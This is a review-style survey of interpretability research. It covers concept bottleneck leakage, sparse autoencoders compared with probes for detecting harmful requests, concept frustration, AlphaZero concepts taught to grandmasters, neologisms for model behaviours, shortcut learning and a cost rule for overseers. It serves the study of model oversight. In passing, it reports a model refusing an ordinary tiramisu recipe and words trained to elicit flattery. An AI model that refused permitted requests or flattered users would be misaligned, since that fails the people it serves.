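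Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the standard bird dataset in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Koh and colleagues had given every photo of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. A network can therefore match every label by recognizing the species and looking up its typical attributes, without checking whether the beak is visible. These labels agree with the annotator's record for the individual photo only about 82% of the time. Classifiers given the annotators' records identified the species in at most 37.5% of photos, while published bottleneck models report over 70%. The records are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, but the concepts alone probably don't explain the difference.

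To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photo each concept score could depend on. A simple classifier using these scores identified the species with 72% accuracy when the scores could draw on the whole bird, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Changing the image network to limit the patch size may have had other effects, and the concept scores also became less accurate. Still, the size of the drop suggests that much of the information came from outside the part of the bird that each concept names.

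Small patches didn't guarantee that the network used the right evidence either. With the majority-vote labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the right part only 18% of the time. The network often used the bird's distinctive head to score concepts about the rest of its body. If a "striped wing" score reflects the head, a person who corrects it after inspecting the wing changes something other than what they intended.

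Auditors can test for leakage by retraining the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images. If the model still predicts well, its accuracy must come from something other than the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test, and also checks whether accuracy drops when the true concepts replace the model's own scores. It found strong leakage in a popular design that needs no human labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead compares a classifier trained on the predicted concept scores with one trained on the true concept labels, and counts any advantage of the first as leakage.

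A low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, because it didn't use its concepts to make the prediction.

### Side channels

Some designs openly let extra information bypass the bottleneck. This helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, but people can't read the extra information. A common example, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score, and uses the lists to make its prediction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that such models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks. The bird audit supports this. With labels for individual photos, the embedding model identified 67.5% of species, but a classifier using only its visible scores identified 52.2%. For the ordinary bottleneck, the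 figures were 58.2% and 57.2%.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that each concept refers to. The embedding model's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, with little sign of this in the concept scores.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel by replacing the channel with an average that ignores the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. Penalizing that reliance can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On one task with celebrity photos, accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%,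 and the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

Debot and Marra also show that readable inputs and a readable formula can conflict. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express that rule, so a model with a simple linear formula needs a side channel to get the answer right. A neural network could compute the answer from the two concepts alone, but its formula would be hard to read.

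### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the labels cover stripes and fur but not scales, a strict bottleneck will have trouble recognizing a reptile. A missing concept can also make the known ones seem to contradict one another, which Parisini and colleagues call concept frustration. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to judge a model by whether its predictions improve when people correct its concepts, and to train it to improve in this way.

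That standard is sensible in familiar conditions. But Espinosa Zarlenga considers it a legitimate concern that leakage can badly damage corrections under distribution shift, when an overseer is most likely to need them. Saralajew and colleagues take a middle position: they accept that some leakage is benign, but want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

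### Do readable concepts help people?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants and finds that seeing a model's concepts helps people only under some conditions. In the first study, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. They were right on 76% of emails without help, 81% when they saw the answer of a model that was right 80% of the time, and 83% when they also saw the model's concepts, such as time pressure. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant.

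The concepts did help when the model was wrong. People who saw them got 68% of those emails right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but this is the kind of help an overseer wants. Bogani and colleagues also ran a second study, with photos of sparrows. From both studies, they conclude that concepts help when the task feels difficult, people can easily identify the concepts, and they actively try out changes.

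### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that overseers can often insist on readable models without losing accuracy. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or income, where she writes that simple models often do about as well as complex ones once the data has been carefully prepared. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula.

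Rudin adds a more general argument. If a great many different models are about equally accurate on a dataset, at least one of them is probably simple. This makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model in a reasonable time.

The other half of the case is against post-hoc explanations, which people produce for a finished black-box model. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model. A readable explanation that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which cases those are.

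Rudin's evidence comes largely from tabular data about criminal justice, credit and health, while the evidence that requiring readable factors lowers accuracy comes mostly from images, where the raw inputs are pixels and somebody has to supply the concepts. The 12-point gap on Places365 therefore doesn't refute Rudin, and the COMPAS example is weak evidence about image models.

Stock data are closer to the tables Rudin has in mind, and the results there are mixed. IPCA, which has linear loadings, performed about as well as one deep successor after trading costs, but nonlinear loadings forecast better in Gu and colleagues' test. IPCA is only partly readable because its factors are still latent.

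An incomplete post-hoc explanation can also be useful. An auditor can check whether a lending model uses postcodes by changing the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. This test is reliable for that one question if no other input stands in for the postcode.

### Sparse autoencoder features against simple probes

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished network, so it is meant to provide readable features without reducing accuracy. If its features match the concepts the network uses, they should also help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. So far, simpler tools have usually done these tasks at least as well.

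In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary probes on the raw activations, using 113 classification datasets. They chose hard conditions in which readable features ought to help, including scarce data, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods didn't consistently improve the results. SAEs also helped expose mislabelled data and spurious patterns, but simple baselines gave similar results.

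A Google DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from training. A linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds. No single SAE feature detected harmful intent well, even on the training data. A combination of about 20 features did well on the training data but noticeably worse on new kinds of message. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

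These two papers share authors, so they aren't fully independent. But *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a different group, also found that SAEs weren't competitive with simple methods at detecting concepts or steering a model's output.

All of these tests start with a known concept and labelled examples of it, which favours probes. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no labels to train a probe on. Peng, Movva and colleagues draw this distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). An auditor could use an SAE to find a candidate feature, collect labelled examples of it and then train a probe for monitoring. The auditor would need to check the candidate first, because many features don't recur when researchers retrain the SAE with a different seed.

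### Reading latent factors in finance

Finance researchers usually interpret latent factors after estimating them, in one of two ways. The first is to remove a company characteristic and measure how much worse the model fits, as Gu and colleagues did. This shows which inputs matter to the model as a whole, but not what any one factor represents. It can also understate a characteristic's importance if the model can get nearly the same information from another.

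The other way is to regress the learned factor on familiar factors, as Conlon and colleagues did. The familiar factors explained so little of each autoencoder factor that naming an autoencoder factor after the familiar factor it best matches would leave most of it undescribed. Rudin finds the same fault in post-hoc explanations.

Each of the conditional autoencoder's factors has one exact description, the list of its weights on the 95 portfolios, but hardly anyone could say in a sentence what that list represents.

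### Attempts to have both

Wang and Singh (2024), in *KAN based Autoencoders for Factor Models*, tried to make the autoencoder itself easier to read. They replaced the network that computes the loadings with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single weight. In principle, an analyst could plot the curves and see how each characteristic affects a stock's loadings. On US stocks from 2000 to 2016, the results were:

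| Factors | Model | Total R² | Predictive R² | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary autoencoder | 11.06% | 0.202% | 0.84 |
| 1 | KAN autoencoder | 11.02% | 0.203% | 0.86 |
| 3 | Ordinary autoencoder | 11.39% | 0.168% | 0.87 |
| 3 | KAN autoencoder | 11.26% | 0.203% | 0.86 |
| 6 | Ordinary autoencoder | 11.29% | 0.188% | 0.91 |
| 6 | KAN autoencoder | 11.32% | 0.214% | 0.96 |

Wang and Singh call the KAN version superior, but its total R² is lower in two of the three comparisons and the differences in Sharpe ratio are tiny. With 17 years of data, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.24. The gains in predictive R² are more consistent, though small.

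The table suggests that using the KAN doesn't reduce accuracy. But Wang and Singh don't interpret any of the factors, so they haven't shown that it makes the model readable. They also found that the network worked best with a linear layer in front of it. That layer mixes the characteristics, so each curve describes the effect of a mixture rather than of a single characteristic such as company size.

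Alouadi and Lehalle (2026), in *The Fundamental Structure of Risk*, go further and name their factors. Their network receives 22 characteristics of each company, including size, debt, sector, revenue by region and news coverage, but no past returns. It divides each stock's membership among several groups. The first factor is the average return of all stocks. Each of the other ten is the return of a portfolio that holds the stocks with above-average membership in one group and shorts the rest. If three stocks have memberships of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 in a group, the average is 0.3 and the differences from it are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Dividing these by 0.6, the sum of their absolute values, gives portfolio weights of 0.50, −0.17 and −0.33.

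Many of the factors are easy to recognize as sectors. Energy companies have about three times as much membership in one factor as other companies do, and another factor consists mainly of utilities. But sector is one of the inputs, so the resemblance isn't surprising. The match is also loose in places. Two factors have information technology as their main sector, and consumer companies are slightly less exposed than other companies to the factor matched to their sector.

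Alouadi and Lehalle tested the model's forecasts of how 239 large US stocks would move together in 2022–2024. The model's error score was 302, against 303 for sparse PCA, 304 for PCA, and 309 for both IPCA and the conditional autoencoder. Its factors also explained 52.6% of the variation in returns, against 51.4% for PCA. Each forecast covers the following 252 trading days, so three years contain only about three separate test periods, and a lead of one or two points could easily be luck. The sample also includes only companies with data on every date from 2011 to 2024, which leaves out those that failed or were taken over.

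The model also worked on companies it hadn't trained on. When Alouadi and Lehalle held out 35 stocks and added them back at test time, the ratio of actual to predicted risk for one standard portfolio barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.839 (1 would be perfect). On this evidence, readable factors did not measurably worsen risk forecasts. The tests don't cover forecasts of average returns, where the learned factors' advantage over Fama and French's was already in dispute.

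## How can an auditor tell a missing human concept from a machine's mistake?

An unfamiliar feature that improves a model's predictions may be a real concept experts lack, or it may be a coincidence in the training data. An auditor can't tell which from the model's accuracy on familiar data, because both kinds of feature raise it. The auditor learns more by changing the conditions or editing the input, then checking whether the feature still leads to the right answer.

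Two networks that read knee X-rays illustrate the problem. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes one that learned to predict how much pain patients reported, using 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation. Some racial differences in pain remain unexplained after accounting for the severity that radiologists see, and according to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the network offered a way to reduce them. The images may therefore show a source of pain that the radiologists' grades miss. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the other network, trained by Hill and colleagues, which predicted with moderate accuracy which patients avoid refried beans. No feature of the knee corresponds to avoiding beans, so the network probably used traces of something related to diet, such as the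 patient's age or the clinic's equipment.

The pain network could have the same fault. Networks can recognize a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans, so this one might predict pain partly from race. An auditor would want to know whether its score still predicts pain among patients of the same race who were examined on the same scanner.

### Concept frustration

Parisini and colleagues propose a way to detect when the experts' list of concepts is incomplete. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both at once, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. This is an example of concept frustration, which occurs when a hidden concept that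 matters for the task makes the known ones relate in ways the experts' ontology doesn't allow.

The test compares two known concepts, r and l, with an unfamiliar feature j from a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between the two known concepts and S the similarity between a known concept and the feature, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The triplet is frustrated if

sign(Zᵣₗ) ≠ sign(Sᵣⱼ × Sₗⱼ)

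In the example, Z is negative because the traveller expects the two distances to oppose each other. Both distances shrink with depth, so both values of S are negative and their product is positive, which disagrees with the sign of Z. The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest absolute product among the features that fail the test. If depth's similarities to the two distances are −0.6 and −0.5, the score is 0.3.

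A mismatch is logically possible because the test relies on a rule of thumb. For instance, three variables can all have correlations of −0.4 with one another, and they would fail the test. A high score gives an auditor a reason to look at a pair of concepts, but it doesn't prove that anyone has misunderstood them.

### Weighting similarity by the task

A sparse autoencoder finds features whether or not the task depends on them, so two concepts can look opposed because of activations that make no difference to the answer. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much it changes the prediction. Let p be the predicted probability of "yes" for some input, and let g record how quickly the log-odds of "yes" change with each activation. The weights for that input are

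F = p(1 − p) g gᵀ

The Fisher information F is a standard measure of sensitivity. It is largest when the model's predicted probability p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. F̄ is the average of F over inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, and the product of two directions q and d is then qᵀF̄d instead of the ordinary qᵀd.

Suppose two activations have average weights of 1 and 0.01, so the second hardly affects the prediction. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. With the weights, it is 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83, so two concepts that looked like opposites affect the prediction in nearly the same way.

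The averaging is essential because the signs can never conflict at a single input, where they depend only on whether each concept raises or lowers the prediction. A linear classifier has the same g at every input, so the test could never detect frustration in one.

### What a missing concept costs in accuracy

Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that anyone could reach using only the known concepts. They assume that all concepts follow a normal distribution and that the right answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of the concepts, plus some noise, is above zero. Then

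best accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(φᵀBₖₖφ / (ψᵤᵀB₀ψᵤ + σ²))

with φ = ψₖ + Bₖₖ⁻¹Bₖᵤψᵤ

Here ψₖ and ψᵤ are the weights on the known and unknown concepts, Bₖₖ holds the covariances among the known concepts, and Bₖᵤ holds the covariances between known and unknown ones. B₀ describes the part of the unknown concepts that the known ones can't predict, and σ² is the noise variance. The numerator is the signal available from the known concepts, including what they predict about the unknown ones, and the denominator is everything else that affects the answer.

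With one known and one unknown concept, weights and baseline variances (Bₖₖ and B₀) of 1, no noise and a covariance of c, the formula reduces to 1/2 + (1/π) arctan |1 + c|:

| Covariance with the hidden concept | Best accuracy from the known concept |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 81% |
| 0 | 75% |
| −0.5 | 65% |
| −1 | 50% |

A model with both concepts is always right. At −1, each rise in the known concept comes with an equal average fall in the hidden one, so the two effects cancel and the known concept alone predicts the right answer no better than chance. An expert concept can therefore look useless in the data even though it has as much influence on the right answer as any other. Dropping it for that reason would be a mistake, because it becomes useful again once someone identifies the hidden concept.

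### How well does the frustration test work?

Parisini and colleagues generated 600 artificial datasets in which a hidden group of concepts was unrelated to the known ones, reinforced the relations among them, or opposed those relations. They then trained concept bottleneck models and unrestricted networks. The averages were:

| Hidden concepts | Bottleneck accuracy | Unrestricted accuracy | Error in reading known concepts | Frustration score |
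|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 78.3% | 93.5% | 2.1 | 0.016 |
| Reinforcing | 71.8% | 93.6% | 40.9 | 0.028 |
| Opposing | 69.9% | 93.6% | 63.7 | 0.037 |

Frustration lowered the bottleneck's accuracy without making the task harder for the unrestricted network. But most of the drop, from 78.3% to 71.8%, also occurred when the hidden concepts reinforced the known ones. The frustration score rose in that case too, so it partly responds to any link with a hidden concept. The formula also assumes that the model identifies the known concepts perfectly. The trained models identified them much less accurately once the hidden concepts were related to the known ones, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

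A simulation of the two-poles example gave an average score of 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat one. The difference was statistically significant, while unweighted similarity showed no such difference. But the flat Earth was supposed to have no frustration and still scored well above zero, so a score like that isn't a warning by itself. The round-Earth data don't quite match the intended pattern either. Parisini and colleagues drew depths evenly from the surface to the centre, which gives the two distances a correlation of about +0.14 across the whole sample. The distances oppose each other only among points at a similar depth.

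The experiments on real data used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, and 887 photos of gulls and terns. In the headlines, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both rise with the intensity of sentiment. For each task, one model was trained on two concepts and another on all three. Adding the third concept lowered the frustration between the other two in both tasks.

The evidence for this is thin. Each comparison uses only ten folds (ten ways of dividing the same data into training and test sets), and the folds share most of their training data. Both comparisons gave p = 0.0488, the largest p-value below 0.05 that the test can give with ten pairs. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 80.5% on headlines and from 63.9% to 75.5% on birds, but neither gain was statistically significant.

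Parisini and colleagues also picked a third concept that they knew would form a frustrated triplet. The experiment shows that the score can fall when someone supplies a suitable concept, but finding one is harder. A lower score also wouldn't prove that the concept is a good one. If the gulls in these photos usually stood on beaches, "beach" might reduce the frustration and raise accuracy on the test photos, then fail on gulls photographed at sea.

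### Human concepts in chess networks

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. Players have named and taught its ideas for centuries, programs play far better than any person, and the result of a game doesn't depend on whether people have words for the ideas behind the moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that researchers could read many human concepts from its activations.

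*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different program, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers, but typically only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

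Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns so that memorized openings don't help. The rules and strategic ideas stay the same. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes fitted to ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the best method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The researchers give the general drop as 10–20%, but their published scores fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, with an average of about 7.6.

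They interpret the drop as a sign that the model memorized patterns without understanding the principles. That is plausible, since the model plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. But the probes were also trained only on ordinary positions, so part of the drop may come from the probes. Training them on 240 Chess960 positions instead didn't reliably help, though that may be too few positions.

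Human concepts don't fade in every strong chess network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found that strategic concepts from the same collection of test positions could be read from AlphaZero's late layers with 90–92% accuracy. The two programs differ in design and training, so we can't tell from this comparison why the concepts fade in only one of them. Fading is also weak evidence that a network chooses moves in a non-human way. A network could use control of the centre to choose a move and then discard that information, because the last layers only have to represent the move.

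### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The strongest evidence that a machine concept can be worth learning comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero for concepts without human labels, kept the ones that were useful and apparently new, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

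AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction v in its activations that could explain the preference:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected continuations, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimizing this sum gives a direction that uses few activations. The inequality reverses for concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

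Many directions satisfy such conditions by accident, so each candidate had to pass two filters. For the first, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later one on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested whether it improved on the rest more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

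The second filter measures novelty only indirectly, because a player may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. The puzzles are more persuasive. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without that weakness, White would have been losing.

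Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
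| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement.

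It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or just learned to look for strange moves when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think that players at this level already look for such moves. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions would help settle the question. The study had a control of this kind for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

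The scoring also counts AlphaZero's moves as correct, so if one of its habits were a mistake, grandmasters who learned to copy it would score higher. In chess this is a small worry, because AlphaZero's strength is well established and other programs can check its moves. For a medical model, an auditor would have to score the doctors against what later happened to the patients, not against the model's answers.

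### New words for machine concepts

Even after the study, Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe the concepts without oversimplifying them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for such concepts. A familiar label can mislead. When OpenAI researchers found an activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron", a name that suggests it measures what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind people that what the activation measures probably differs from sentiment in ways they haven't found yet.

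Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing language can describe anything, if the description is long enough. They accept that this may be true, but reply that people can't easily reuse a paragraph or combine it with other ideas, as they can with a word. They also doubt that larger models will solve the problem by converging on human concepts, since a system that does things people can't do is likely to have more concepts that people lack.

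Researchers can create a new word for a language model by adding an entry to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, the language model Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and researchers trained a new word to produce the answers with high scores. When users asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's scoring. When users asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2. In one of those answers, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. So the word carries some information about which answers Gemma scores highly, but the effect is modest.

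Hewitt and colleagues count a new word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful. Suppose a model's concept of a good answer matches ours, except that longer answers count as better. Someone who knows this can ask for a short answer that is "good" in the model's sense and check the result. This standard is practical, but people can use a word successfully without knowing what it means.

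In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the meaning more directly. They trained new words for seven behaviours, such as flattery and very short answers, and asked the model to describe each word. They then put the description into the prompt in place of the word. If the description is right, the model should behave in the same way. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour, the longer descriptions 83%, and the best single synonyms 39%. One description failed badly, producing only 32% of the change for a word that made the model use "like" more often.

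A description can also pass this test and still mean nothing to a person. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for one cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Both models respond to "lack" as a request for brevity, but hardly any reader would guess that. An auditor could check whether a person understands a machine concept by giving them the description and asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new cases. The grandmasters' final puzzles were a similar test, except that the grandmasters had been given examples instead of a description.

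None of this shows that the concept is a good one, because people could also coin a word for a model's worst behavior, describe it accurately and predict its effects.

### Shortcuts also predict

Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on features that predict well in training but not in use. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, lists several known cases, including models that detect a collapsed lung from the presence of a chest drain and a dataset in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fractures perfectly. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so most patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. If 800 of 1,000 collapsed lungs in a hospital's archive show a drain, a model that relies only on drains will find 80% of those cases but almost none among patients who have just arrived.

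*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides in training, but not in deployment. A missing human concept also adds information that the known concepts lack, but it continues to do so in deployment. An auditor therefore cannot tell the two apart using training data alone.

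*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Its own definition compares two features on cases where they imply different answers. If the model follows the feature that implies the wrong answer, that feature is the shortcut.

An auditor who finds unfamiliar features in a chess program's deep layers can't tell from their depth whether they are insights or errors. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread across the whole network. Shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the core one.

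### Tests that separate the two

An auditor who suspects a particular feature can run several tests. A missing concept and a shortcut should give different results:

| Test | If it is a missing concept | If it is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Use data without the suspected context | The feature still predicts | Accuracy falls |
| Find cases where the feature and the expert concepts disagree | The feature is often right | The feature is usually wrong |
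| Edit the feature without changing the right answer | This is hard to do, because the feature bears on the answer | The prediction changes anyway |
| Hide the part of the input that should matter | Accuracy falls sharply | Much of the accuracy remains |
| Teach the feature to people and score them on real outcomes | They improve, including in new settings | Any gain disappears in new settings |

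*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses the first test. The researchers trained models on sounds that came with a misleading background, such as birdsong with wind, then tested the models with and without that background. For four pairs of sounds, the models recognized the target better when the background was present, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. There was no such evidence for dogs and clocks, so a model may not use a suspicious pattern even when its training data contains one.

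Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make the same distinction for text in *UNMASK*. They studied two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but this doesn't show that either model relies on it. Their system uses a language model to propose surface patterns like this one and keeps those whose link to an answer also holds in a separate part of the data. It then looks at cases where the pattern is present but the usual answer is wrong. Finally, it rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while preserving the relationship between them, and measures how much the prediction changes.

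BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. On a separate task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, the system found no pattern that the models relied on. The edits can show that a model uses a pattern, but they can't show that the pattern is irrelevant. Here, the language model that proposed the patterns also labeled them irrelevant, and it could mislabel a real concept that nobody has recognized yet.

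Medical researchers edit images in a similar way. *RoentMod* adds signs of one disease to a healthy chest X-ray and checks whether a model also raises its estimate for other diseases. Existing models often did. Some diseases occur together, so a small rise may be reasonable, but a large one suggests that the model hasn't learned to tell them apart.

Hiding part of the image is simpler but less reliable. *Mask of Truth* compared accuracy with different regions masked and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but none for glaucoma, an eye disease. The researchers warn that a model may use the wrong feature within the correct region, which masking can't detect.

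Like the inductive bias probe, all these tests depend on someone suspecting the right thing. If every hospital in a study uses drains in the same way, testing on a new hospital won't expose a model that relies on them. The auditor has to find patients with collapsed lungs who haven't yet been treated, and will only know to look for them if someone already suspects the drain.

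## How should an overseer decide when the two disagree, and how far does the evidence from markets apply?

An overseer usually has to choose between a learned model and the experts' account before anyone has run every useful test. The choice depends on how much the learned model gains while conditions stay the same and how much more it loses if they change. Markets provide plenty of data on the gain, but for many AI systems there is almost no data on the loss. An overseer also needs to know whether the system will report what its internal variables represent, which no market test measures.

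### A break-even rule

The following rule is this reference's own illustration, not an established standard. Suppose an overseer must pick either the learned model or the experts' model for the coming year. If conditions stay the same, the learned model saves an amount a. If they shift, it costs b more than the experts' model would. With p as the chance of a shift, the expected benefit of picking the learned model is

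(1 − p)a − pb

This is positive as long as

p < a/(a + b)

If a = 2 and b = 18, say in millions of dollars, the limit is 2/20, or 10%. The learned model then has an expected benefit of $1 million if the chance of a shift is 5%, and an expected loss of $1 million if the chance is 15%.

The answer depends heavily on the stakes. In these invented cases, the learned model has the same advantage in ordinary conditions each time:

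| Use | a | b | Rely on the learned model if the chance of a shift is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting customer emails | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| The example above | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Reading hospital scans | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Controlling a chemical plant | 2 | 1,998 | 0.1% |

Medicine has long used thresholds of this form. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) credits the idea to Pauker and Kassirer (1980). If correctly treating a sick patient is worth five times as much as correctly leaving a healthy one alone, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.

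In the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues, the unrestricted network was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the concept bottleneck on ordinary photos and 14.5 points less accurate after the backgrounds changed. If all errors are equally bad, the concept bottleneck is the better choice when more than about 14% (2.4/16.9) of photos have changed backgrounds.

Splitting the work between the models leaves the limit, a/(a + b), unchanged, because if the learned model handles half of the cases, a and b both halve. But splitting caps the worst loss and lets the overseer keep comparing the two models.

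### Why b is the hardest number to estimate

Every ordinary month provides new evidence about a. History gives a rough idea of p. For example, the breaks that Coqueret and Laguerre found in market relationships came about two decades apart, which suggests a chance of around 5% a year. But b depends on how both models perform in conditions nobody has seen, how much their mistakes cost, and how long it takes someone to notice.

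The experts' model may also fail. In stock markets, predictors with a risk-based explanation faded about as much as the others, so b could be small or even negative. In the bird experiment, b was easy to measure only because the researchers chose the shift.

Estimating b from past shifts can also give the wrong limit. Suppose nine out of ten shifts are mild, with b = 2, and the tenth is severe, with b = 162. The average b is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 162 = 18, so the correct limit is 10%. An overseer who has seen only mild shifts will put b at 2 and the limit at 50%. Even after five shifts, there is a 59% chance that none was severe.

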